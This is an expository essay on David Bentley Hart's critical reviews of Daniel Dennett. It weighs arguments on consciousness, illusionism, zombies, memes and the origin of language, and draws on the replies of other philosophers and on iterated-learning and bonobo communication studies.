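# David Bentley Hart's Critique of Daniel Dennett and the Computational Theory of Mind

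## Hart's two reviews and the theory of mind they attack

David Bentley Hart, an Eastern Orthodox theologian and philosopher, has written two long, hostile reviews of books by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). Dennett held that evolution accounts for the whole of the human mind. He also defended the computational theory of mind, the view that the brain is a kind of computer and that thinking is a kind of computation it carries out. Hart thinks the comparison is worthless because he believes nothing a computer does resembles thought.

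Dennett taught at Tufts University, where he co-directed the Center for Cognitive Studies. His best-known books include *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Susan Blackmore (2024) recalls him as one of the "Four Horsemen" of the New Atheism, with Richard Dawkins, Christopher Hitchens and Sam Harris. Hart's books include *The Beauty of the Infinite*, a translation of the New Testament, and *The Experience of God*, which argues among other things that brain chemistry cannot account for consciousness. He returned to the subject at length in *All Things Are Full of Gods*, a dialogue in which four pagan gods spend six days discussing the nature of mind (Christianity Today, 2024).

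### The two reviews

Hart's *Daniel Dennett Hunts the Snark* (First Things, January 2007) reviews *Breaking the Spell*, in which Dennett offers an evolutionary account of religion and proposes research to test it. Hart replies that "religion" is too loose a term to define an object of study for an experimental science. He adds that a natural origin would not count against any religious belief, since Christian theology already regards the human desire for God as natural.

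The 2007 review never discusses computers, and it mentions *Consciousness Explained* only to disparage it. Its use of the word "functionalist" can mislead readers familiar with the philosophy of mind, where functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. Hart uses the word for the view that religion evolved because it benefits people or societies. He calls Dennett's account "nonfunctionalist" because Dennett compares developed religion to a parasite, which can flourish at its host's expense. The parasites are memes, Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by being copied, and Hart's contempt for that idea is the review's main contribution to the later quarrel.

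Hart makes nearly all his criticisms of Dennett on consciousness and computers ten years later, in *The Illusionist*, a thirteen-page review in the Summer/Fall 2017 issue of *The New Atlantis*. It covers *From Bacteria to Bach and Back: The Evolution of Minds*, the book in which Dennett drew together five decades of work. Hart calls Dennett's method "essentially fabulous", meaning that Dennett tells a story, with many assertions and too many missing transitions, where he ought to argue step by step.

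### Dennett's theory in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*

Whether Dennett's argument is missing transitions depends on what its steps are, and Hart's summary of them is not the only one. Several philosophers reviewed the book more patiently, including Thomas Nagel in The New York Review of Books (2017), who rejects its conclusion about consciousness as firmly as Hart does.

Dennett begins with the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between two pictures of the world. The manifest image is the world as we experience it, with its people, colours, sunsets, haircuts and dollars. The scientific image is the world as the sciences describe it, made up of things like molecules, electrons, gravity and quarks. Dennett takes the scientific image to show the world as it is in itself, and he wants to know how a world of molecules came to include creatures to whom it looks so different. He also extends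 Sellars's idea to every organism, even bacteria. An organism's manifest image consists of the few features of its surroundings that it can detect and respond to, such as food, poison or a predator. This image shows in the organism's behaviour, so a bacterium need not be aware of anything to have one.

Natural selection is the first stage. Dennett borrows a definition from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith: the members of a population vary, the variations lead some to reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the variations. Under those conditions, well-designed bodies and behaviour accumulate without a designer. Dennett calls this Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning", because people had always taken skilled design as a sign of an intelligent mind. It produces what he calls competence without comprehension, which means doing something well without understanding it. Hane Htut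 Maung (2020), in a review for *Synthesis Philosophica*, explains the idea with one of Dennett's examples. An antelope fleeing a predator will sometimes leap high in the air. One suggested reason is that the leap advertises the antelope's fitness, so the predator turns to slower prey. Dennett thinks this reason is real and explains why the behaviour persists, even though the antelope is unaware of it.

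Maung accepts the example only in part. The antelope may not understand the signal, but it plausibly understands that the predator is a threat, and that understanding helps to drive the leap. If so, some comprehension is at work much earlier than Dennett allows. Maung adds that not all biologists share Dennett's habit of explaining traits by their usefulness to ancestors. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, for example, argued that history and the constraints of bodily development also shape traits. Hart makes a related but deeper objection, that Dennett often shows that a trait would have been useful without showing that it was possible.

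Dennett next turns to Alan Turing, whose work he considers a second strange inversion, matching Darwin's. The machine Turing described in the 1930s reads one symbol at a time and looks up in a fixed table what to write, which way to move and which line of the table to use next. With the right table it adds correctly every time, though no step requires any knowledge of arithmetic. One machine of this type, the universal machine, can compute anything computable. In a talk for Big Think, Dennett said that we send children to university to acquire comprehension and suppose that competence will follow. He said Darwin and Turing showed that this is backwards, and that comprehension results from many competences rather than producing them.

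Yet beavers and antelopes have plenty of competences and do not write philosophy. Dennett's explanation of the difference is culture. David Lindeman (2018), in a review for *Philosophy in Review*, sets out the ladder of creatures on which it rests:

- Darwinian creatures have behaviour that biological evolution has fixed.
- Skinnerian creatures learn from the consequences of what they do.
- Popperian creatures try out "hypotheses" before they act.
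- Gregorian creatures live in a culture that hands them ready-made tools for thinking.

Only human beings clearly belong to the last group, and Dennett thinks that memes put them there. Godfrey-Smith's definition does not mention genes, so it can apply to a song, a superstition or a way of wearing a cap, provided that people copy it with variations and some versions spread better than others. Words are Dennett's favourite example. Like a virus, a word needs a host to reproduce, and it dies out if nobody passes it on. Because words are discrete units that people recognise across different accents and typefaces, they can be copied very accurately, and so culture can accumulate. Dennett supposes that language began without a plan, perhaps when sounds became attached to thoughts that early humans already had. Language then let people talk about what was absent, store knowledge outside their heads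 and attend to their own thoughts.

Dennett writes that all the brilliance in the world "arises ultimately out of uncomprehending competences", compounded over time into systems that are more competent and hence more comprehending. He declines to say where in evolution the first real understanding appeared, because he thinks understanding comes in degrees. He applies the same reasoning to the brain. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), he insists that no inner person in the brain does the understanding. The inner person's work has to be divided into smaller jobs and distributed until what remains is the activity of billions of neurons, each oblivious to the larger result. Dennett concedes that how neurons produce understanding this way is still an open question.

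Hart and Lindeman present this part of the theory in different orders. In Hart's summary, competences accumulate until some of them become comprehension, and then, after another unexplained event, language arrives. In Lindeman's outline, language comes first. Children who learn a language learn to give and ask for reasons, they come to represent those reasons to themselves, and comprehension and self-consciousness emerge together from the practice. This difference affects Hart's charge that the theory is missing transitions. If Lindeman has Dennett right, the theory does not have to get from blind mechanism to full understanding before anyone could speak. It still has to explain how language could start among creatures that understood very little, and Hart attacks that account too.

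The last stage gave Hart his title. Dennett compares the manifest image to the desktop of a computer. The little tan folder on the screen is useful because it hides the complicated machinery, and nothing compact inside the computer corresponds to it. Dennett calls this a user-illusion, and he thinks evolution has equipped each species with a set of them. The word "illusion" is stronger than his meaning, since he says that the things we see and handle are "not mere fictions but different versions of what actually exists". Hart leaves out that qualification when he summarizes the manifest image as simply a collection of useful illusions.

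Dennett holds that our sense of a private inner show is a user-illusion, a simplified version of our own brain activity that arose because people needed to tell one another roughly what they were up to. In his 2018 paper, he explains that eyes and ears turn light and sound into trains of nerve impulses. A screen turns the signals stored on a DVD back into the original colours, but nothing in the brain turns nerve impulses back into colours for someone to watch. The impulses only have to guide behaviour. Dennett concludes that the nervous system has no place for qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks, if the term means intrinsic properties of events in the brain. Nagel says that when he looks at the American flag and seems to have red stripes in his visual field, Dennett must say that the stripes are not there and that the only reality is a process in his visual cortex.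 Lindeman, who is mostly sympathetic, thinks the desktop comparison breaks down here, because on Dennett's view the screen and the user are illusions as well.

### Hart's history of the problem

Hart finds René Descartes's picture of a separate soul lodged in a mechanical body as absurd as Dennett's theory, and he offers a historical account instead. For Aristotle and the medieval philosophers who followed him, nature was itself something like a mind, an order of purposes and intelligible relations, and human intellect was its clearest expression. Seventeenth-century thinkers then adopted a new method of inquiry, which left purpose and felt quality out of the description of matter. At first they assigned these to the immaterial soul. Descartes was remarkable, Hart says, only because he was the first to try to fit the mental systematically into a universe that otherwise ran as a mindless machine,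 and "the 'problem' of the mental" dates from that attempt. Later thinkers disliked the split between soul and matter, so they turned the method into a theory of everything, in which mind is a by-product of mindless causes. Hart regards Dennett's project as a late example of this, an attempt to explain the mind using a picture of nature that people had constructed by leaving the mind out.

Nagel accepts much of this history. He also says that physics advanced by excluding the mental, but he concludes that science must expand to include new kinds of facts, and he does not call for a return to Aristotle. The history therefore gives a reason to doubt that present-day physics describes everything. It gives much less reason to believe that nature is mind-like, and in the review Hart makes that part of his case tentatively, writing that perhaps both images are accurate, or perhaps only the manifest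 image is.

### Reception

Sympathetic outlets mostly quoted the 2017 review. Mosaic (2017) ran an approving extract that November under the headline *Sorry, Daniel Dennett, the Mind Is Nothing Like a Computer*. A Christian blogger on Patheos praised the review's treatment of both Dennett and Descartes. Mind Matters (2019), a site on natural and artificial intelligence, presented it alongside a milder review by the philosopher David Papineau, who had advised readers to take Dennett's theories with a pinch of salt.

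Two critics did more than quote Hart. Stephen Downes, a researcher in online education, published *Consciousness*, an essay he put at 14,500 words, on 14 November 2017. He says he is not defending Dennett, though he thinks him "more right than wrong". He works through Hart's review to present his own view that consciousness is sensation and that the best explanation of sensation is the stimulation of layers of neurons. He compares consciousness to fire, which is nothing more than the burning. Downes agrees with Hart that the problem of consciousness did not exist before Descartes, and considers this a good reason for Dennett to start with Descartes.

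The philosopher John Holbo replied on the group blog Crooked Timber on 9 December, in *The Fallacy of Unnatural Deceleration?* (2017). Holbo places himself far closer to Dennett than to Hart but admits he enjoyed the review. He complains that its mocking tone leaves Hart no room to treat any of Dennett's ideas as wrong but not obviously wrong. Holbo's post prompted a harsher verdict ten days later on the blog Phylobotanist (2017), that the review hardly contained an argument to answer.

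Dennett is not known to have replied to either review. First Things printed two readers' letters about the 2007 piece, one angry and one delighted, with a response from Hart. In his 2018 paper, Dennett argues by name with Nagel and two other philosophers of consciousness, David Chalmers and Ned Block, but does not list Hart in the references.

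## The argument from conscious experience

In his 2017 review, Hart lists many features of the mind that he thinks physical causes cannot explain, including qualia, the fact that thoughts are about things, the logical order of reasoning, and our attachment to truth, goodness and beauty. He gives most of these a sentence or two but argues at more length from conscious experience. Those arguments rest on introspection and on what words like "illusion" mean, so a reader can check them without experiments.

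### Does unity need a unifier?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), revised in 2025, opens with a driver, Mary, who is waiting at a red light. She sees protesters crossing the road, hears a song on the radio and feels the warm steering wheel, and she has these experiences together, as parts of one scene. Hart thinks that materialism probably cannot account for this unity. His argument runs:

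1. We could perceive nothing, not even the difference between two things, unless we grasped several things together.
2. If some part of the brain does the unifying, that part has parts of its own.
3. Anything with parts needs something else to unify it.
4. So the unifying part would need a further unifier, and so on without end.

He adds that if the series did end, whatever stood at the end would already have to understand the variety of experience it was organising.

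The third step is the doubtful one. The encyclopedia sorts theories of unity by comparing them to two ways of explaining why John and Mary Jackson are relatives. We might say that both belong to the Jackson family, or we might point to the chain of parents and children that connects them. Barry Dainton's theory is of the second type. He says that experiences belong together because they stand in a basic relation to one another, which he calls co-consciousness. Nothing else has to join them, so no regress starts. Tim Bayne begins with the whole and says that experiences belong together when they are parts of one larger experience. His theory doesn't start the regress either, because the larger experience is not a separate organ that gathers up the smaller ones.

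Dennett could accept most of Hart's regress, because he also denies that the brain contains an executive who takes everything in. But he draws the opposite conclusion, that if an inner observer would need another inner observer, it was a mistake to suppose the first one. The philosopher Keith Frankish (2016) argues in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* that once the brain has made a discrimination, no other system has to make it again, and many unintelligent subsystems can share the work of reacting to it. The only unified audience is the whole organism. The magazine Prospect explained in its review of Dennett's book that he sees the self as a "centre of narrative gravity", a story we tell to make our jumbled minds more coherent.

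Hart could reply that shared work explains how Mary can report the crowd and the song together, but not why it feels like something to experience both at once. An exact physical duplicate of Mary that had no experience, if such a thing is possible, could still report both, so the unity of her reports is different from the unity of her experience. The regress is therefore a problem for materialism only if felt experience can't be explained physically, and Hart needs a separate argument for that.

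Hart also claims Kant as an ally, but Kant examined a similar argument and rejected it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant calls it the "Achilles" of arguments about the soul, because it seems to survive even the closest scrutiny. According to the argument, if several beings each think one word of a verse, none of them thinks the whole verse, so a thing made of parts cannot have a thought, and the thinker must be simple. Kant answers that nobody can prove this. A thought's unity may be collective, produced by many things acting together, as the motion of a body is the combined motion of its parts. We have to think of ourselves as a single "I", but we cannot infer from this what we are made of. Hart's appeal to Kant does have some basis. Michael J. Olson argues in *Critical Idealism and Transcendental Materialism* that Kant still treats the unifying activity of thought as metaphysically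 exceptional.

### The pleonastic fallacy

Hart's more general objection is that Dennett's gradualism relies on what Hart calls the pleonastic fallacy, the attempt to explain a difference in kind by adding up many small differences in degree. Hart holds that physical events and first-person experience differ absolutely, and that no number of small quantitative steps adds up to an absolute difference. Since Dennett's accounts of evolution and the brain contain only small steps, Hart concludes that they cannot explain experience.

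Downes replies that consciousness comes in degrees, with none in rocks, a minimal amount in plants, more in animals and the most in human beings. Hart thinks the origin of consciousness must be like walking from India to China, where a person crosses the border at a particular step. Downes compares it instead to walking from south Asia to north Asia, where a person ends up somewhere plainly different but leaves the south at no definite point.

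Hart would probably answer that experience is either present or absent. It can be faint or vivid, but even the faintest experience is still an experience, and a rock has none. Downes's own scale starts at zero. Someone walking north gets slightly further north with every step, but a series of unconscious states gets no closer to consciousness until the first conscious state occurs.

Downes also replies that "emergence" means the appearance of a pattern we recognise. Albert Einstein's ancestors did not get steadily cleverer until they produced him. Great intelligence is one of the forms human beings can take, and people recognised it when it appeared. On this view, the sudden change is in our perception of the pattern. That seems right about genius, but it is an awkward account of consciousness because it relies on observers who are already conscious.

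The Phylobotanist blogger points instead to how children develop. Every human being starts as one cell, with no consciousness, and gradually becomes conscious. This is a good answer to anyone who says that small physical steps cannot lead to consciousness, since they do so in every human life. It does not show how they do it, or whether experience begins at a definite moment. Hart therefore has to argue that the steps fail to explain consciousness.

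That brings the dispute back to Hart's premise about an absolute difference. Downes denies it, since he explains consciousness as the firing of neurons. In his thought experiment, your eyes are separated from your brain so that you can watch your own neurons through a microscope while a friend prods you with a hot iron. Every prod brings pain and a burst of firing, and Downes concludes that the pain is the firing. Hart would say that they merely happen together. Each man assumes what the other denies, and "fallacy" is the wrong word for Dennett's reasoning, since it is faulty only if Hart is right about the difference.

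### Illusions and seemings

Dennett has a way around this dispute, because he denies that there is any gap to cross. If our private inner show is a user-illusion, nobody has to explain how matter produced it, only why we believe in it. Hart thinks this position refutes itself:

1. If consciousness is an illusion, then it seems to someone that they are conscious.
2. Nothing can seem any way at all to a being without consciousness.
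3. So if consciousness is an illusion, someone is conscious, and it is not an illusion after all.

Hart writes that "illusions are possible only for conscious minds". Downes objects that cats and even thermostats can fall for illusions. His thermostat, he says, "thinks" the house is cold when he opens a window. But it is far from clear that a thermostat thinks anything, and Downes himself puts the word in quotation marks.

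Frankish has a better answer, which depends on the meaning of "seems". When I say that a wall seems red, I may mean that I am having an experience with a reddish feel, or that I am inclined to judge that the wall is red. Frankish agrees with Hart that it would be self-defeating to explain an illusory feeling with a real one. He says that introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of complicated physical states in the brain, which leads us to judge that these states have a simple felt quality, and that no further experience lies behind the judgment. He borrows an analogy from Nicholas Humphrey, who compares sensations to an impossible solid triangle. No such triangle can exist, but Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that looks like one from the right angle. Frankish does not expect the illusion of consciousness to disappear when we learn how it works, any more than a visual illusion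 does.

If seeming can be a disposition to judge, Hart's second premise is no longer true by definition, and his argument fails as a proof. This doesn't show that illusionism is true, and Frankish admits that its defenders still have to explain why the illusion is so vivid. Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, tries to explain it by proposing that we unconsciously draw mistaken inferences about our own sensory states, partly because we intuit that we are infallible about them. Karak (2024), in *What if We Seem to Seem and Not Seem?*, objects, much as Hart does, that the supposed illusions themselves seem some way to us. Pete Mandik goes further than Frankish. In *Meta-Illusionism & Qualia Quietism* (2016), he doubts that anything even seems "phenomenal" to anyone, because philosophers explain that word only with other technical terms that lead back to it.

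Dennett did answer this objection when the philosopher Galen Strawson made it a year after Hart. In *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), an essay for The New York Review of Books, Strawson calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He gives the example of a hypnotist who makes you feel intense pain. You have no injury, so someone might call the pain illusory, but you are still in pain. Strawson argues that we cannot separate how the pain seems from how it is.

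In a letter to the magazine, Dennett protests that he does not deny consciousness: "it just isn't what most people think it is". The illusion, in his view, is that we are directly acquainted with special properties called qualia. He says that having cancer tells people only how the disease seems to them, although some think it tells them something fundamental about it. He thinks the same is true of having experiences. Strawson replies by quoting Dennett's earlier work. In 1991 Dennett allowed that we seem to have qualia and denied only that we have them. By 2007 he wrote that "there are no real seemings", and that our judgments are about qualia in the way that novels are about their characters. Strawson concludes that Dennett can say consciousness exists only because he uses "consciousness" to mean the brain's ways of handling information.

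If Dennett meant only that people have a bad theory of consciousness, Hart's argument would not apply to him, since people can have a bad theory of something real. The passages Strawson quotes suggest that Dennett meant more. If so, the hypnosis example is a serious difficulty, and the comparison with cancer does not remove it, because a tumour can exist before anyone feels it but it is hard to see what an unfelt pain would be. An illusionist has to say that being in pain is just having the distress, the complaints and the urge to escape, with nothing felt beyond these. Many people will find this incredible, but Hart charged that it is contradictory, and neither he nor Strawson shows that it is.

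Readers who side with Hart on this point may still accept less than he wants. He says that simply having convictions makes you aware of your "irreducibly private conscious experience". Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New essay in draft* (2016), a blog post announcing his commentary on Frankish, would instead define consciousness by examples, counting sensations, vivid emotions and dreams as conscious but not the release of growth hormone. We can then agree that experience exists without also agreeing that it is private, non-physical or impossible to be wrong about.

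### What could a zombie believe?

Dennett's remarks on zombies draw some of Hart's strongest mockery. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being physically just like a person but without experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* (2003), zombies behave as we do, and some spend a lot of time discussing consciousness. In the book under review, Dennett imagines a reader who claims to know that they are not a zombie that "unwittingly" imagines it has real consciousness. He answers, "No, you don't," arguing that the only support for this conviction is its vehemence. Hart retorts that a zombie could not unwittingly imagine anything, since it has no consciousness to imagine with.

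If imagining means picturing something in the mind's eye, Hart is right by definition. But Dennett needs only the sense in which imagining something means believing it falsely. Your zombie twin has a brain exactly like yours, and it says "I know that I am conscious" as firmly as you do. Frankish points out that even philosophers who think consciousness is non-physical generally accept that zombies would have beliefs about consciousness, with the same causes and effects as ours, though perhaps with different contents. Hart assumes that only a conscious being can have beliefs. He could argue for that, but it is not part of the definition of a zombie.

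Frankish uses the example to argue for illusionism. If the brain processes that lead your twin to insist that it is conscious also lead you to insist that you are, then your insistence is no evidence that you are right. Hart's best response is that you know you are conscious by having the experience, not by hearing yourself insist on it. Frankish argues that you have to represent an experience to think about it, and a representation can be wrong, so even if you knew the experience directly, your thoughts about it would not be certain. That reply works only if the mind is a system of representations, which Hart does not grant.

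Dennett did once write "We're all zombies", but he warned in a footnote that quoting the line out of context would be dishonest. Frankish explains that an illusionist can say we are zombies if zombies lack only the special felt qualities. He adds that it is wrong to picture zombies as dark inside, because an inner life is a form of self-awareness, and a being with exactly our brain would have one. Dennett's book is less clear about this. Prospect's reviewer noted Dennett's insistence that "it is like something to be you", but found almost nothing in the book about sensations or feelings and could not tell what Dennett thinks they are.

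### Which image comes first?

Near the end of his review, Hart asks why anyone should trust the scientific image over the manifest one. Scientists build their picture of the world by observing, reasoning and choosing methods, all within the world as they experience it. The manifest image, by contrast, is always present to us and, Hart says, we cannot doubt it. If the scientific image depends on the manifest one, scientists cannot dismiss the manifest image as an illusion without discrediting their own evidence.

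But scientists often use appearances to correct other appearances. Frankish cites change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene, as evidence that we overestimate how much detail we see. The experimenters who discovered change blindness also relied on their own eyesight. Such corrections are harmless as long as most observations still hold. And we can doubt what our experiences are even if we cannot doubt that we are having them.

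James Tartaglia makes a narrower version of Hart's argument. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, he agrees with Frankish that if everything is physical, felt experience must be an illusion. Unlike Frankish, he rejects the premise that everything is physical, partly because he thinks it would undermine our basis for forming a physical picture of the world. An illusionist can reply that scientists need reliable judgments, and that a person can read a thermometer correctly with or without qualia. Judgments about our own experience are more open to doubt, because we can check what we see against instruments and what other people see, but we have no second view of our own minds from the inside.

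Strawson agrees with Hart that the brain as neuroscientists describe it has no priority over the brain as its owner experiences it, but he is a materialist. He argues that physics gives us only numbers and equations, which leave open what matter is like in itself, so we do not know enough about matter to say that it could not be conscious. If he is right, Hart cannot simply assume an absolute difference between physical events and experience, and the charge of pleonastic fallacy loses its main premise. Hart responds only briefly to such views in his review, saying that "materialist panpsychism", the view that all matter has some form of mind, merely moves the puzzle down to the level of atoms.

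Downes, too, ranks experience first. He compares the scientific image to the Hubble Telescope, a useful human creation, and says the only reality we experience is sensation. He still thinks neurons are the best explanation of sensation.

### Wrong, but not obviously wrong

Hart begins his answer on zombies by saying that it is hard to reply without mockery, and he is almost embarrassed to have to state his point about illusions. Holbo responds to the remark about mockery by saying that a writer going at Hart's speed cannot slow down for a less obvious mistake without spoiling the tone of the whole review. He calls this the fallacy of unnatural deceleration, after an ancient argument that heavenly bodies cannot slow down, and admits he has often committed it himself. The passages on illusions and zombies support his complaint, since both depend on words with two senses and Hart considers only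 one.

Rob Chametzky, a commenter on Holbo's post, defends Hart's style as right for the magazine. He presumes that almost everyone who read the review there already believed Dennett was wrong, so a slower and more careful argument would have served no purpose. Chametzky is not a follower of Dennett, and he recommends the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criticisms to readers who want something more technical. His defence explains Hart's tone only by assuming that Hart was not trying to persuade anyone who disagreed with him.

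## The argument from language and cultural transmission

Hart claims that memes could not have produced minds, and that no simpler form of language could have come before the languages we know. Both claims are testable, and experiments with people, apes and neural networks bear on them.

### The case against memes

In the First Things review, Hart concedes that people copy one another's habits and ideas and change them along the way. He objects to the claim that ideas spread as genes do, for their own benefit, with people merely carrying them. Hart thinks people's memories, intentions and desires already explain why they adopt an idea. A science of memes, he writes, would be "a science based on a metaphor", or really on the fact that "meme" sounds like "gene".

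Deliberate choice doesn't rule out evolution, however. Farmers choose which wheat to sow, and wheat still evolves. Hart's objection works better as a challenge to explain what the word "meme" adds. If we already know why people adopted an idea, we learn nothing more by calling it a meme. The word is useful only if some cultural traits spread, or take the shape they do, for reasons nobody had in mind.

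Hart also complained in 2007 that nothing could refute the theory. *Breaking the Spell* explains the earliest religious impulses as useful adaptations, and most later religion as parasitic memes. If a practice turns out to be useless, Dennett can explain it by memes instead of genes. This is a fair complaint about anyone who picks the explanation after seeing the evidence, but it doesn't show that the two explanations are untestable together. Biologists explain some of a sick animal's behaviour as benefiting the animal and some as benefiting a parasite, and they can investigate which one benefits.

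In the 2017 review, Hart makes the more serious charge that the theory is circular. He says a meme could only be a convention or a meaning, and meanings exist only for creatures whose thoughts are already about things. He concludes that memes are products of minds and cannot have made minds, since nothing can result from its own effects. He calls it "pure gibberish" to say that words reproduce like a virus, because people adopt and use words intentionally.

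Dennett would reject the first step. He defines memes as ways of behaving that people pick up by watching and listening, and a way of behaving need not mean anything to the person who copies it. Children, for example, acquire an accent without trying. If creatures copy some habits more than others, selection can begin before anyone understands what the habits are good for. Downes makes a similar reply, pointing out that it is very hard to invent an internet meme on purpose and that people usually recognise one only once it is spreading. His example is weak, since everyone who shares an internet meme already has a mind and a language.

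Dennett's answer breaks the circle for the abilities that he uses memes to explain. Creatures with modest minds produce habits, and those habits make the minds of later generations less modest, so nothing has to produce itself. Writing is an uncontroversial example. People invented it, and it gave their descendants abilities that the inventors lacked. But the answer doesn't explain the modest minds at the start. Before an ape can copy another ape's action, it has to pick that action out from everything else going on, and that already looks like attention to something. Dennett explains this stage by natural selection, so he doesn't need memes for it. If Hart is right that natural selection could never make one thing be about another, then natural selection can't explain how the copying starts.

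Dennett wrote that bedbugs and mice mindlessly glean "semantic information" about living alongside human beings. Hart replies that "there is no such thing as mindless semantics". He accepts that natural selection might preserve a useful link between a behaviour and some feature of the environment, but he thinks a sign requires more, because its users can separate it from what it stands for and combine it with other signs in new contexts. Part of this disagreement is over the word "semantic". The rest is more useful, because Hart names abilities that researchers can look for, including in creatures that may have them only in part.

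### Merge and the missing proto-language

Dennett supposes that early humans passed through proto-languages, forms of communication intermediate between animal calls and full human language. Hart counters with the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that humans have an innate grammar. The recent form of Chomsky's theory, minimalist syntax, reduces the core of that grammar to a single operation, Merge. Merge joins two items into a unit, which it can then join to something else.

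In the sentence "Eagles that fly can swim," Merge joins "that" to "fly" and the result to "eagles", forming the unit "eagles that fly". It also joins "can" to "swim", and then joins the two units. English speakers turn the sentence into a question by moving "can" to the front: "Can eagles that fly swim?" The question is about swimming, even though "fly" comes before "swim". Speakers link "can" to the main verb, "swim", because "fly" is inside the unit "eagles that fly". Linguists say that "can" is structurally closer to "swim" but linearly closer to "fly".

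Hart argues that nothing resembling language is possible without this difference between structure and word order, and that the difference exists only in language. He says that all known languages have a full grammar and that nature contains no trace of a primitive one. He adds that even reconstructing a proto-language is "logically impossible", because every attempt will secretly rely on the powers of a complete language.

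Commenters on Holbo's Crooked Timber post discussed this claim. J-D wrote that the stage between having language and not having it is everywhere, since every child passes through it. Z answered that newborns are already sensitive to syntax in ways that nobody can teach an adult chimpanzee. SusanC agreed that children are not a counterexample, because one would need a creature that gained a reproductive advantage from partial language. She suggested that we don't find any because we can tell little from bones and fossils about how well their owners could talk, and because creatures with full language probably outcompeted the rest. Her explanation is a good answer to Hart's point about the lack of traces, but it doesn't address his claim about logic.

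Z's main objection does address that claim. Z is convinced by minimalist syntax but still finds Hart's argument incomplete, because it shows only that memes cannot explain human language if minimalist syntax is right. Hart never states or defends that condition. Other researchers reject Chomsky's theory, and *The language faculty that wasn't* sets out a rival, usage-based account of how we come to embed phrases inside other phrases. Because Hart's conclusion depends on one side of a scientific dispute, it is not a truth of logic.

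Even if Chomsky is right, Hart's conclusion doesn't follow. Merge needs items to combine, and Hart himself says that the theory requires fully formed concepts before there is any grammar. A creature with thirty words and no way to combine them would be consistent with the theory, and its vocabulary would be a simple proto-language. Hart could reply that even one genuine word requires a mind that understands signs. Perhaps it does, but then his objection is about meaning and no longer depends on Merge.

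Chomsky is also an awkward ally for Hart. Chomsky treats Merge as a computation, and in the version of the theory Hart describes, a single mutation introduced it. Hart himself calls Merge an "elementary computational function" and a "simple algorithm". He likes the theory because it implies that language appeared suddenly, which is hard for a gradualist like Dennett to accept. But anyone who thinks human grammar is an algorithm running in the brain accepts the computational theory of mind, at least for grammar.

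### Languages that nobody designed

Before 2008, several researchers had used computer simulations to argue that a language becomes more regular simply because each generation has to learn it from the last. The linguist Derek Bickerton compared this work to looking for your car keys where the street lamps are. Kirby, Cornish and Smith tested the idea on people in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (2008).

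They used 27 pictures of moving objects, combining three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion, and gave each picture a random label of two to four syllables. The first participant studied 14 of the labelled pictures and then typed labels for all 27. Those answers became the "alien language" that the next participant had to learn, and so on through ten people. Participants were only trying to remember the labels. They did not know that they were learning from one another, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures.

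The languages became much easier to learn. On a scale from 0, for a perfect copy, to 1, the average error in the first four chains fell by 0.75 between the first generation and the last. Late in some chains, participants gave the same label as their predecessor for every picture, including the 13 they had never studied. They could do this because the labels now followed rules. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiralled was "poi". The languages had also shrunk, from 27 words to between two and five.

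In a second experiment, the researchers blocked this shortcut. When one label covered several pictures, they showed the next participant the label with only one of those pictures. The error still fell, by 0.43, and the final languages kept between 12 and 23 words. One language developed labels with separate parts for colour, shape and motion, except for one irregular word, "renana", for a bouncing red circle.

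The idea of memes helps explain cases like this one. Every participant intended to copy the labels, as Hart says people do with words, but none of them intended to create the rules. Labels that fitted a pattern survived because the next learner could guess them. The experiment is also evidence against Hart's remark in First Things that researchers have nothing to quantify in complex cultural realities, although a toy vocabulary is much simpler than the art, religion and morality he had in mind.

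The experiment is much weaker evidence about how language began, because its subjects were university students who already had a language. Kirby and colleagues answer that the students' native language cannot be the whole explanation, since similar students produced vague words in one experiment and three-part words in the other. They are right about the form of the labels, but all the students already knew that a string of letters could name a picture, and Hart wants to know where that ability came from. The three-part labels also contain no phrases within phrases, so they don't show how Merge could have evolved. The labels do combine meaningful parts without a full grammar, which makes it harder to believe that a proto-language is logically impossible.

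Later experiments removed more language from the task. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, dropped the pictures and asked people to recall meaningless sequences. Each person's answers again became the next person's material, and the sequences took on statistical properties like those of language. *Hierarchical structures emerge from the cultural transmission* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which hierarchical structures appeared in a non-linguistic task. The learners in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* (2014) had no language, which directly answers the objection about human subjects. These studies suggest that structure can build up without an existing language. But the further the tasks move from language, the less their results bear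 on signs, which are the basis of Hart's argument.

### Do bonobos combine meanings?

A better test would be an animal that combines signs in the wild. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) reported one in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*. The University of Zurich's press release, *Bonobos Combine Calls in Similar Ways to Human Language*, explains what they were looking for by comparing two kinds of combination. A "blond dancer" is both blond and a dancer, so the two meanings add up. A "bad dancer" need not be a bad person, because "bad" modifies "dancer". Linguists call the second kind nontrivial, and recent studies had suggested that animals lack it.

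According to Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet spent five months in a reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. She made 700 recordings and noted some 300 details about the circumstances of each, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The team built a map that placed calls used in similar circumstances close together, and compared the positions of seven single calls with those of their combinations. Four combinations seemed to have meanings built from their parts, three of them in nontrivial ways. The New York Times (2025) described a high hoot, which attracts the attention of distant bonobos, followed by a low hoot, which expresses excitement. Berthet thinks the pair may be a call for help. The team concluded that the common ancestor of humans and bonobos was combining calls at least seven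 million years ago.

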